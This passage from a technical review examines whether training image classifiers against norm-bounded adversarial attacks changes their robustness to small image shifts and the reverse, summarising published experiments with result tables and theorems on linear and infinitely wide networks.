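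The guarantee weakens quickly as crop shifts get larger, and at nine pixels the bound for 140-pixel crops is only 42%. DINOv2 exceeds this bound, keeping its label under every such shift for 89.5% of photographs, compared with 84.2% without crop selection. To extend the guarantee, Shifman and Weiss suggest scoring rules that find the meaningful part of a picture, so that new content at the edge would seldom be selected.

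## Does training against norm-bounded attacks protect against shifts?

Experiments published between 2017 and 2020 suggest that training against norm-bounded attacks doesn't reliably protect against shifts. Training against l-infinity attacks made an MNIST network far more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way did somewhat worse or slightly better than a standard one, depending on which score was used.

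### Standard and l-infinity-trained networks on the same grid

Engstrom and colleagues ran their shift test on two l-infinity-trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The networks were similar to those of Mądry and colleagues, and both were trained on perturbations found with PGD. The range of shifts and the black edges were the same as before.

| Images | Training | Unshifted accuracy | Random shift | Worst of 25 shifts | Retention |
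|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 98.6% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| MNIST | l-infinity | 98.7% | 93.7% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 88.5% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 80.2% | 78.2% | 59.0% | 73.6% |

On MNIST, the two networks are almost equally accurate on unshifted digits, but the worst shift lowers the standard network's accuracy by 9.5 points and the l-infinity-trained network's by 64.5. The edge created by shifting is unlikely to be the cause, because the digits already have a black background.

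The training did not make the MNIST network more fragile in general. Under the worst rotation of up to 30 degrees, without shifts, it kept 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the standard network. When the search could combine shifts and rotations, its accuracy fell to 1.2%, while the standard network's fell to 26.0%.

Engstrom and colleagues have no l-infinity-trained network for ImageNet, so their evidence on this question comes only from images 28 or 32 pixels wide. Their black-canvas results don't include an l-infinity-trained network either.

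### Why the CIFAR-10 verdict depends on the score

On CIFAR-10, the standard network is 7.2 points more accurate than the l-infinity-trained network under the worst shift, but its retention is 2.1 points lower. The two scores rank the networks differently because the l-infinity-trained network starts from 80.2% accuracy instead of 92.6%. It loses 21.2 points to the worst shift, while the standard network loses 26.5.

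Worst-case accuracy matters more for someone choosing a classifier, and the standard network is better by that measure. Retention is more relevant to whether the training changed the network's sensitivity to shifts. Because the unshifted picture is one of the 25 positions tested, retention is the share of initially correct pictures that stay correct at every position.

Even retention may be biased towards the l-infinity-trained network, because the two networks start with different sets of correct pictures. The pictures that only the standard network gets right are probably harder, and it probably misclassifies them more easily when they are shifted. Suppose the standard network gets right every picture that the other one does, plus an extra 12.4% of the test set. If it stays correct under the shifts on 58% of those extra pictures, the two networks have equal retention on the pictures they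 share. If it stays correct on fewer, the standard network has higher retention on the shared pictures. This is quite possible, since its retention is 71% over all the pictures it gets right and the extra ones are probably harder. The published totals don't show which is the case.

Adding random crops to standard training raises CIFAR-10 retention by about 20 points, and the effect of l-infinity training is small by comparison.

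### A weak search reverses the ranking

The choice of search matters here too. The next table gives accuracy when the search could use both shifts and rotations.

| Search | MNIST, standard | MNIST, l-infinity | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid, 775 candidates | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

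Under grid search, which finds far more failures than gradient search, the l-infinity-trained network is less robust than the standard one on MNIST and more robust on CIFAR-10. Gradient search gives the opposite ranking on both datasets: l-infinity training appears to help slightly on MNIST and to halve robustness on CIFAR-10. Gradient search was much more effective against the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network than against the standard one. One possible reason is that adversarial training smooths the loss, which would make the gradient a better guide, but Engstrom and colleagues don't investigate this.

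Based on these results, they claim that the two kinds of robustness are largely orthogonal, meaning that gaining one doesn't bring the other. They also added l-infinity perturbations to shifted and rotated pictures and found that the losses of accuracy roughly added up, as one would expect if the two changes exploited different weaknesses. "Orthogonal" fairly describes the CIFAR-10 result, but it understates the MNIST one, where l-infinity training did serious damage.

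### Larger training limits and random shifts

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, tested whether the damage grows with the strength of the training. They trained networks with PGD, using epsilon values from 0.1 to 0.4 on MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. For one of the two Tiny ImageNet networks, they went only up to 4/255. On CIFAR-10 they also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack can move the network's prediction far from its original value.

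They then shifted the test images by random horizontal and vertical amounts and filled the gap with black. They took the nearest pixel value instead of interpolating, so fractional shifts did not blur the images. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same, and plotted it against the largest allowed shift fraction. They report that consistency falls as the training epsilon grows, on all four datasets and with both TRADES and PGD.

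Most of the range in these plots is far beyond small shifts. The shift fraction goes up to 0.8, or about 26 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image. If the horizontal and vertical shifts are independent and uniform over that range, on average only 36% of the image stays in view, compared with about 90% at a fraction of 0.1. Only the leftmost eighth of each plot covers shifts as small as those of Engstrom and colleagues.

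It's unclear how much consistency falls at a fraction of 0.1, because Kamath and colleagues plot the shift results as curves without giving numbers and don't discuss small shifts separately. All the curves start at 100%, since a shift of zero can't change a prediction, so networks can differ only at nonzero shifts.

The random shifts of Engstrom and colleagues give an indirect check, because both studies use almost the same range of shifts and base their CIFAR-10 networks on the design of Mądry and colleagues. A random shift lowered the accuracy of the standard CIFAR-10 network by 4.1 points and that of the l-infinity-trained one by 2.1, so l-infinity training did not appear to make the network more sensitive to small shifts. On MNIST it did appear to, as the drop in accuracy was 0.7 points for the standard network and 4.9 for the l-infinity-trained one. The size of epsilon may contribute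 to this contrast. Kamath and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with limits of up to 0.4, while the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is about 0.03.

### Unchanged predictions and lower accuracy

Consistency also counts changes between two wrong answers, which makes it hard to compare networks of different accuracy. For example, say a small shift leaves the prediction unchanged for 97% of the pictures that a network gets right and 80% of those that it gets wrong. If these rates hold for two networks, one with 93% accuracy and one with 80%, their consistencies are 95.8% and 93.6%. The second network's consistency is lower only because it has more wrong answers, which are less stable.

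Kamath and colleagues defend their score by arguing that consistency and accuracy are reasonable substitutes for each other when ordinary accuracy is high. They also plot both scores for rotations on CIFAR-10 and find the same trend. But the high-accuracy condition probably doesn't hold on CIFAR-100, where PGD training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74.9% to 56.3%.

The supplement to *Can we have it all?* gives exact accuracies for rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. They show how much the choice of score matters, though for rotations rather than shifts. The last column divides accuracy on randomly rotated pictures by accuracy on unrotated ones.

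| Images and network | Training | Unrotated accuracy | Random rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 36.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | PGD | 80.1% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TRADES | 79.4% | 32.2% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 83.7% | 33.5% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% |
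| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard | 74.9% | 20.3% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 56.3% | 19.4% | 34.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated pictures by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, while accuracy on unrotated pictures fell by 11 to 19 points, so the ratio of rotated to unrotated accuracy rose in every case. As with shifts on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks lost a smaller share of their correct answers but still classified fewer rotated pictures correctly.

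### Shifts among ten common perturbations

Laugros and colleagues compared adversarial robustness with robustness to ten perturbations that cameras and industrial systems often produce. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs from each of five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish). Their standard network, a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation, was 83% accurate.

They trained four more networks on adversarial pictures, each with a different attack. Two of the attacks were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. The other two were versions of these that push the picture towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The limit on the size of the change varied at random from picture to picture, between about 1/255 and 13/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

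Laugros and colleagues set the range of each perturbation, except the vertical flip, by increasing it until the standard network began to lose accuracy, and then further until the picture became disturbing for people to look at. They don't give the range of shifts in pixels, so it is unclear how small the shifts were. Their score is accuracy on the perturbed pictures divided by accuracy on the original ones. Retention has the same form but includes a search for the worst case.

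| Perturbation | Standard network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.78–0.79 |
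| Mean | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |

Laugros and colleagues base their claim of independence mainly on the mean, which hardly changes even though PGD training made the network more robust to attacks. Under a PGD attack with full access to the network, the PGD-trained network kept 42% of its accuracy, while the standard one kept almost none.

They also tested the reverse by training a network on all ten perturbations and then attacking it. Its score for shifts rose from 0.89 to 0.98, but it was no better than the standard network against adversarial attacks. When the attacker had full access, both networks scored close to zero, so a loss of robustness could not have been detected. Attacks computed on a different network were weaker and more informative. With FGSM, the standard network scored 0.68 and the augmented one 0.67, and with PGD both scored 0.73. Because the augmented network had trained on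 ten perturbations at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of shifts.

Independence is a better description of the mean than of the individual perturbations. Adversarial training considerably improved robustness to noise and blur but considerably reduced it for contrast, brightness and shifts, and these effects happened to cancel. With a different set of ten perturbations, the mean could have gone up or down. All four adversarially trained networks lost 6 to 8 points on shifts. Their lower ordinary accuracy can't fully explain this loss, because the score already divides by it.

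Adversarial training helps against noise because noise changes each pixel value separately, much as an l-infinity attack does. A shift changes pixels along outlines by far more than the training limit. Laugros and colleagues suggest the more general explanation that adversarially trained networks rely on different image features than standard networks do, but they did not test it.

### Random crops as a possible explanation

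The average-case results now point in different directions. Dividing accuracy on randomly shifted pictures by accuracy on unshifted ones gives the following changes.

| Study | Images | Random crops in standard training | Ratio, standard | Ratio, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | MNIST | No | 99.3% | 95.0% |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNet, five classes | No | 89% | 81–83% |
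| Engstrom and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 95.6% | 97.4% |

Adversarial training hurt in the two cases where standard training had no random crops. It did not hurt on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network was probably trained with crops too, since they were part of the usual procedure. Training with crops may produce a tolerance to small shifts that adversarial training doesn't undo. This is a guess, because there are only three cases and they also differ in images, networks and training limits. A direct test would train the same network with and without crops and with and without l-infinity attacks, but none of these studies includes all four combinations.

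### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of how networks trained against norm-bounded attacks handle shifts. The closest in scale, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Its "random perturbations" change hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, but do not shift the image. Its other tests use geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and drawings and other artistic versions of the classes.

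Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns, which they call adversarial examples although the patterns are not norm-bounded perturbations. The networks learned to cope with patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with patterns in new colours. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore fail to carry over even to a closely related one. They did not retest the link between norm-bounded training and shifts.

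Recent work on shifts focuses on architecture. *Alias-Free ViT* reports high "adversarial accuracy", but only against shifts, not norm-bounded attacks. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also use their modified networks to measure how similar two images look to people, which a small shift should barely change.

A retest could now avoid much of the ambiguity in the CIFAR-10 result. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison labels 93.6% of unperturbed images correctly, slightly more than the standard network of Engstrom and colleagues. If the robust network were compared with a standard network of similar accuracy, using worst-case accuracy or retention would lead to nearly the same result.

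## Does robustness to shifts weaken a classifier against norm-bounded attacks?

Experiments published in 2021 suggest that making a small network fully invariant to cyclic shifts makes it easier to attack with norm-bounded changes. There is much less evidence that robustness to shifts of a few pixels has the same effect, and reducing aliasing, which is one way to achieve that robustness, may even make these attacks harder.

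### One network with eight paddings

In the best-controlled of these experiments, Singla and colleagues varied how shift-invariant an MNIST network was without changing its number of filters. The network had a single convolutional layer with 1,000 filters, each 28 pixels wide, the full width of an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits over the image in only one position, so the layer works like a fully connected one, and shifting a digit lines it up with different weights. Singla and colleagues then padded the image by wrapping its content around the edges. Adding more padding gave each filter more positions and made the digit's location matter less.

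| Cyclic padding (pixels) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

With 27 pixels of padding, each filter would cover every cyclic position equally often, which would make the network exactly invariant. With 28, the filters cover some positions one extra time, which may be why consistency is 97.8% rather than 100%.

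Singla and colleagues attacked each network with PGD in the l-infinity and l2 norms, and found that the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. Since the filter size stayed the same throughout, this is fairly direct evidence that invariance itself reduces robustness. They present the results as curves, without exact figures.

The experiment tests a very strong kind of invariance, though. A consistency of 18% is not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Engstrom and colleagues' standard MNIST network still labelled 98.6% of digits correctly after random shifts of up to 3 pixels, so the shifts behind these consistency figures are probably much larger. With full padding, the network has to recognise a digit anywhere in the frame, even one that the edge splits in two. The experiment doesn't show how much robustness to norm-bounded attacks a network loses when it learns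 to tolerate shifts of only a few pixels.

The attack was also fairly weak, taking ten steps of ε/5 from one random starting point. Ten such steps can cross the whole l-infinity range, but a longer search with several starting points could find more failures, and perhaps more in some networks than in others. Kamath and colleagues found that going from 10 steps to 100 lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 only from 45.1% to 43.3% at 8/255. Singla and colleagues' networks had no adversarial training, however, and their gradients may guide a short search less well.

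### Cyclic padding under a stronger attack

Gavrikov and Keuper, in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of padding and four filter widths, ten times in each setting. They attacked the trained networks on 1,000 test pictures with AutoAttack, which runs a fixed series of attacks, each only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack with zero padding and with cyclic padding.

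| Filter width (pixels) | Ordinary training, zero | Ordinary training, cyclic | Adversarial training, zero | Adversarial training, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 10.4% | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| 7 | 29.1% | 17.9% | 37.4% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 39.2% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 31.1% |

The ordinary networks scored below chance at the study's larger limits of 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. Their figures in the table presumably refer to the smaller limits of 1/255 and 0.1, so they cannot be compared with the figures for the adversarially trained networks.

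Cyclic padding did worst in every row, behind zero padding and the two kinds that repeat the outermost pixels or mirror the content next to the edge. Accuracy on unperturbed images explains little of this. On those images, zero and cyclic padding differed by less than a point among the ordinary networks. They differed by 2.0 to 6.5 points among the adversarially trained ones, but the gap under attack was larger at every filter width.

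These results fit those of Singla and colleagues, because cyclic padding is one of the conditions for exact invariance to cyclic shifts. But invariance can't be the whole explanation. In ordinary training with 3-pixel filters, padding with repeated and mirrored edges gave 4.9% and 5.8%, hardly better than cyclic padding, although neither makes a network invariant to cyclic shifts. The adversarially trained networks give clearer evidence that invariance matters, because repeated and mirrored edges came within about a point of zero padding and only cyclic padding fell well behind.

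Edge pixels may also give an attacker more influence under cyclic padding. A 3 by 3 filter covers a corner pixel in only four positions with zero padding, but in nine with cyclic padding, as it does any other pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper found that attacks often change pixels near the border by unusual amounts. They also cite earlier work in which zero padding made networks more invariant to translation and cyclic padding appeared to break the invariance, contrary to what the theory for cyclic shifts suggests. Their network also subsamples, so wrapping the edges can make it exactly invariant only to certain shifts.

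### Fully connected networks, AlexNet and transformers

Singla and colleagues' other experiments compare different architectures. The table lists the shift consistency of each group. In every row, the less consistent networks were more robust to PGD as the allowed perturbation grew.

| Images | Less shift-invariant networks | More shift-invariant networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected, 16–21% | One convolutional layer, invariant by design |
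| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 34.8%; a three-layer perceptron, 29.2% | ResNets, above 75% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 78.1% | Other convolutional networks, above 85% |
| ImageNet, with pretraining on a larger collection | Two vision transformers, 78.1% and 83.5% | Two ResNets, 87.2% and 88.3% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothes), the two groups were about equally accurate before the attack. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on unperturbed images but less accurate under attack, especially when the limit on the perturbation's norm was large.

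The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet and the perceptron started with lower accuracy than the ResNets but lost it much more slowly under attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet also started with much lower accuracy than the other networks, so better ordinary accuracy can't explain its lead under attack. However, a network that fits its training images less closely may also react less sharply to small changes for reasons unrelated to shifts, which could explain the lead instead.

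Singla and colleagues considered one alternative cause, batch normalisation, which earlier research had linked to adversarial vulnerability, but found that AlexNet was much more robust even than VGG networks without it. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest another possible cause, filter width. Widening the filters of their ordinary network from 3 to 9 pixels raised its accuracy under attack from 8.5% to 39.2%, a much larger effect than they found for padding, and lowered its accuracy on unperturbed pictures by only 2 points. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, while VGG uses 3-pixel filters throughout, and a fully connected layer in effect has filters as wide as the picture. However, Gavrikov and Keuper note that another study found no benefit from wider filters, so this explanation is also uncertain. Filter width can't explain the results of the experiment with eight paddings, because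 every filter in it was 28 pixels wide.

The small sample is another weakness. The ImageNet comparison of convolutional networks depends on AlexNet alone, since it is the only one with low consistency. The comparison with transformers involves four models from two families, and the families differ in how they process images as well as in how they respond to shifts.

Later in 2021, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* reached a different conclusion about transformers. It argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size, training data and training method. With a unified training setup, transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks trained with the usual transformer recipes were about as robust as transformers, both to small perturbations and to attacks that alter a patch of the image. According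 to a summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the comparison paired a small transformer, DeiT-S, with a ResNet-50 and included AutoAttack.

If training recipes can close the gap, they may also have caused the one that Singla and colleagues measured. Their four models were all trained on the same two image datasets, but the rest of their training may have differed. The transformer result is therefore weak evidence that shift invariance makes a classifier more vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks. The experiment that changed only the padding is better evidence on this question.

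### A case in which invariance helps

Singla and colleagues also built a case in which the convolutional network is harder to attack. They used two classes of artificial data, with each example a row of 2,000 numbers, and measured the average l2 size of the change an attacker needs.

In the first dataset, the rows of each class were random, but all rows were orthogonal to one another. In the second, one class contained sines and cosines that complete an odd number of cycles, and the other contained those that complete an even number. The table gives the size of the required change for different class sizes.

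| Data and network | 50 rows per class | 100 rows per class | 200 rows per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random rows, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

With random rows, the attacker needs a change about three times as large to fool the fully connected network as to fool the convolutional one. With waves, the convolutional network is harder to fool, and the attacker needs a change two to three times as large as for the fully connected network.

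Shifts affect the datasets differently. Shifting a random row produces a row unlike any in the class. Its shifted versions together span all 2,000 dimensions, and a shift-invariant network must give them all the same label. Shifting a sine produces a mixture of the sine and cosine with the same number of cycles. Both are already in the class, so the shifts add no dimensions for the invariant network to handle.

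To test whether the number of dimensions matters in itself, Singla and colleagues made a third dataset in which every row of a class shares a common component of strength p. This keeps the classes at least √2 · p apart, however many rows there are. They tested only fully connected networks on it. At p = 0, the required change fell from 0.106 with 50 rows to 0.060 with 200. At p = 0.3, it fell only from 0.181 to 0.170. The distance between the classes thus predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions did. They tentatively conclude that shift invariance harms robustness when it brings the classes closer together, and that whether it does so depends on the data.

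Photographs differ from both the random rows and the pure waves. Like a wave, an object keeps its class when it moves, but a shifted photograph usually isn't a mixture of other photographs in the dataset. The artificial data therefore can't show which case photographs resemble, but they do show that invariance doesn't always weaken a network.

### Training on shifted pictures

Most engineers get robustness to shifts from augmentation, and Kamath and colleagues tested whether this weakens a classifier against norm-bounded attacks. They trained networks on images shifted randomly both horizontally and vertically, and varied the maximum shift from 0 to 50% of the image width in steps of 10%. They attacked the networks with l-infinity PGD on unshifted images and recorded the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged.

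On CIFAR-10, they report that networks trained with larger shifts became more stable under shifts and less stable under attack. They found the same trend on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, although the Tiny ImageNet shifts went up to only 30 or 40%. This test avoids one weakness of the architecture comparisons because it changes the training images while keeping the network's design fixed.

Most of these shifts are large. Shifts of up to 50% in both directions can leave as little as a quarter of the picture, and leave about 56% on average. A network trained this way often has to recognise an object from a fragment, which could weaken it for reasons unrelated to invariance. Shifts of up to 10%, or about 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, leave at least 81%. The evidence on small shifts therefore comes from comparing the 10% curve with the curve for training without shifts. Kamath and colleagues don't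 give figures for either curve or discuss this comparison separately.

Their supplement's rotation results show how such a loss of robustness might arise. For each MNIST test picture, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Training on rotations of up to 180 degrees reduced the average l2 distance from about 5 to below 4, and accuracy under an l-infinity attack of size 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%. But rotations of 180 degrees are a severe change, and on CIFAR-10 the same training also lowered a VGG-16's accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 92.9% to 85.0%. As with shifts, counting unchanged predictions doesn't fully separate robustness from accuracy.

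Differences between these networks also appear only under weak attacks. At 8/255, the VGG-16 was correct on 0.05% of pictures without rotation training and on none with it, so neither version had useful robustness. Kamath and colleagues partly addressed this by training networks first on shifts of up to 10, 20 or 40% and then on adversarial examples at 8/255. They report the same trend, but the adversarial training also cancelled the improvement in shift robustness.

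Milder training may barely weaken a classifier against norm-bounded attacks. When Laugros and colleagues trained a network on ten common perturbations, it became more robust to shifts, and its robustness to attacks computed on another network hardly changed.

### Less aliasing and norm-bounded robustness

Research on aliasing links better handling of shifts to better robustness against attacks. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that adversarially robust networks have less aliasing in their subsampling layers than other networks. Adversarial training could reduce aliasing as a side effect, so this finding alone doesn't show that aliasing makes networks vulnerable.

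*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) replaces ordinary subsampling with a version that removes the frequencies too high for the coarser grid, much as the alias-free networks do. The paper reports that combining this pooling with FGSM training substantially improved robustness and prevented catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks learns to resist them but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks such as PGD. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more reliable training. The later pooling method in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* also avoids spectral leakage, a distortion that a sharp frequency cut can introduce, and aims for robustness without adversarial training.

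A row of pixels shows how aliasing could help an attacker. Suppose a network keeps every second value, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. Without a blur, the attacker can raise or lower each kept value by the full ε, independently of its neighbours. If the network first blurs the row with (1, 2, 1)/4, each kept value depends half on its own pixel and a quarter on each neighbouring pixel. Changing a pixel between two kept values now moves both by the same amount in the same direction, so it doesn't help the attacker raise one and lower the next. Only the kept pixels contribute to this alternating pattern, which reaches a strength of ε/2 instead of ε.

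A uniform brightening by ε passes through the blur at full strength, but the blur increases the l2 norm an attacker needs to raise every kept value by ε. Without the blur, the attacker has to change only the kept pixels, which are half of the total, whereas with it the smallest such change adds ε to every pixel, making the l2 norm larger by a factor of √2. This protection is limited, since later layers could amplify the fine detail that the blur has weakened, and the attacker's pattern with it.

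A fully shift-invariant network can't use a feature's position in the image to tell two classes apart, even if position is a strong clue in the training images. If the remaining differences between the classes are faint, a smaller perturbation is enough to change the network's prediction. With the waves, invariance removed no useful evidence, because the number of cycles doesn't depend on position.

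Reducing aliasing and making a network fully invariant to shifts are separate changes. Zhang's blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by only about two points, and the network still used zero padding. Adaptive polyphase sampling makes a network with wrapped edges exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts but doesn't remove aliasing. Less aliasing could therefore help against attacks while full invariance hurts. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same network with a blur, adaptive sampling, both or neither, and attacking all four versions with AutoAttack. If the explanation is right, the blur should help and adaptive sampling should hurt.

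### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of an alias-free network under strong norm-bounded attacks. The closest is *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), which attacks convolutional networks that have rotation- or scale-equivariant layers and no adversarial training. Its theoretical analysis predicts that such layers increase the distance to the nearest harmful change, as estimated by a method called CLEVER, because they restrict the functions a network can represent and make its gradients more regular. This conflicts with the trend Kamath and colleagues found for rotation, but there the extra invariance came from training on rotated pictures, in networks with and without rotation-equivariant layers. Equivariant layers and heavy augmentation could affect robustness differently, and neither result concerns small shifts.

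*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) offers indirect evidence that anti-aliasing and adversarial training change a network in different ways. It measures curvature, or how sharply a network's internal description of a scene changes direction from one video frame to the next. Zhang's anti-aliasing blur reduced the curvature of ResNet-50 only slightly, while adversarial training reduced it below that of the video itself. The blur had a clearer effect in AlexNet. Curvature doesn't measure robustness, so the blur could still give a network some resistance to attacks.

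If full shift invariance does make a network easier to attack, designers may be able to relax it without losing much practical robustness to shifts. Singla and colleagues suggest giving up invariances that a network doesn't need for good performance. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tested the alias-free XCiT in its strict form and in relaxed versions, some of which keep information about position. The strict form had a clear advantage under the worst cyclic shift. Under crop shifts and fractional shifts, which are closer to what a camera produces, the versions performed more alike. The tests don't show whether relaxing exact cyclic invariance makes the network any harder to attack with norm-bounded changes.

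## Is a conflict between the two mathematically unavoidable?

A conflict is avoidable in some simple tasks, where a single rule withstands both shifts and small-norm changes. Three theorems from 2019 to 2021 point to a conflict, but each applies to a particular kind of classifier or an artificial dataset. Their results depend on their assumptions, especially about whether a shift disturbs the features that small-norm noise leaves intact.

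### Linear classifiers and mean brightness

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold T. For a picture with d pixels x₁, …, x_d and weights w₁, …, w_d, the total is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Singla and colleagues proved that such a classifier can label every cyclic shift of its training pictures correctly only if every picture in one class has a higher mean brightness than every picture in the other. The classifier with the largest margin gives all pixels the same weight, so its output depends only on mean brightness.

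The proof averages the total over all d cyclic shifts of a picture. During these shifts each pixel value visits each position once and so meets each weight once. If xˢ is the picture after a shift by s places and x̄ is its mean brightness, then

(1/d) Σₛ w·xˢ = (w₁ + … + w_d) · x̄.

If every shifted version of one picture scores below T and every shifted version of another scores above it, their average scores also fall on opposite sides of T, so the two pictures must differ in mean brightness.

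The same equation limits the margin. For each picture, the lowest total over all shifts is at most the average, and the highest is at least the average. The gap between one picture's lowest total and another's highest is therefore at most the sum of the weights times the difference in mean brightness. To make margins comparable, Singla and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1. The sum of the weights is then at most √d, reached when every weight is 1/√d, so the largest possible margin is √d times the smallest difference in mean brightness between the classes.

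### A white dot and a black dot

Their main example has two classes with one picture each, a white dot and a black dot, both on a grey background. For example, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, with brightness running from −1 (black) through 0 (grey) to 1 (white).

If the dots never move, the best linear classifier uses only the dot's pixel. Its total is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, so the margin is 2. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to change the picture by 1 in the l2 norm, which erases the dot and leaves plain grey.

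This classifier fails when the dot moves, because its total is then 0 for both colours. To recognise the dots everywhere, a classifier must give all pixels the weight 1/28. The total is then 1/28 for a white dot and −1/28 for a black one, so the margin falls from 2 to 2/28, or about 0.07. An attacker can move the image with the white dot to the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/784, a change of 1/28 in the l2 norm. Each pixel changes by only about a sixth of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, and the white dot is still plainly visible.

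The margin is 2/√d, so it shrinks as the picture grows. At 224 by 224 pixels it is 2/224, or less than 0.01.

How much shift invariance reduces a linear classifier's margin depends on the data. At 28 by 28 pixels, a linear classifier can separate an all-white picture from an all-black one with a margin of 56 whether or not it is invariant, since shifting the pictures changes nothing. The sine and cosine waves in the experiment by Singla and colleagues, described earlier, all have a mean of zero, so no linear classifier can separate all their shifted versions. A shift-invariant convolutional network did separate them, so this limit doesn't apply to neural networks in general.

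### Infinitely wide networks

Singla and colleagues connect the linear result to neural networks by making the simplifying assumption that a network has infinitely many filters. Training such a network with a squared error is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a new picture's label from its similarity to the training pictures. The network's design determines the measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel.

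For a fully connected network with two layers and no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), the similarity between pictures z and x is

k(z, x) = (1/π) · [2(π − φ) z·x + |z||x| sin φ],

where φ is the angle between the two pictures as vectors and |z| is the length of z. The training set consists of a picture x with label +1 and its exact opposite −x with label −1, as with the white and black dots. The prediction for z is then proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of z·x and changes the angle to π − φ, but it leaves the sine term as it was. The sine terms cancel, and the difference is 2 z·x. The network as a whole is nonlinear, but its decision boundary for these two pictures is linear.

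In the convolutional version, the filters wrap around the edge and the network averages over all positions at the end. The similarity between two pictures is the average of k over all pairs of patches, one from each picture. The same cancellation leaves a product of two sums, one over all patches of z and one over all patches of x. Across all patches of a picture, each pixel appears exactly once at every place within a patch, so each sum depends only on the picture's total brightness. The convolutional network therefore classifies z by its mean brightness alone, and on the dots it has the same margin of 2/√d as the invariant linear classifier.

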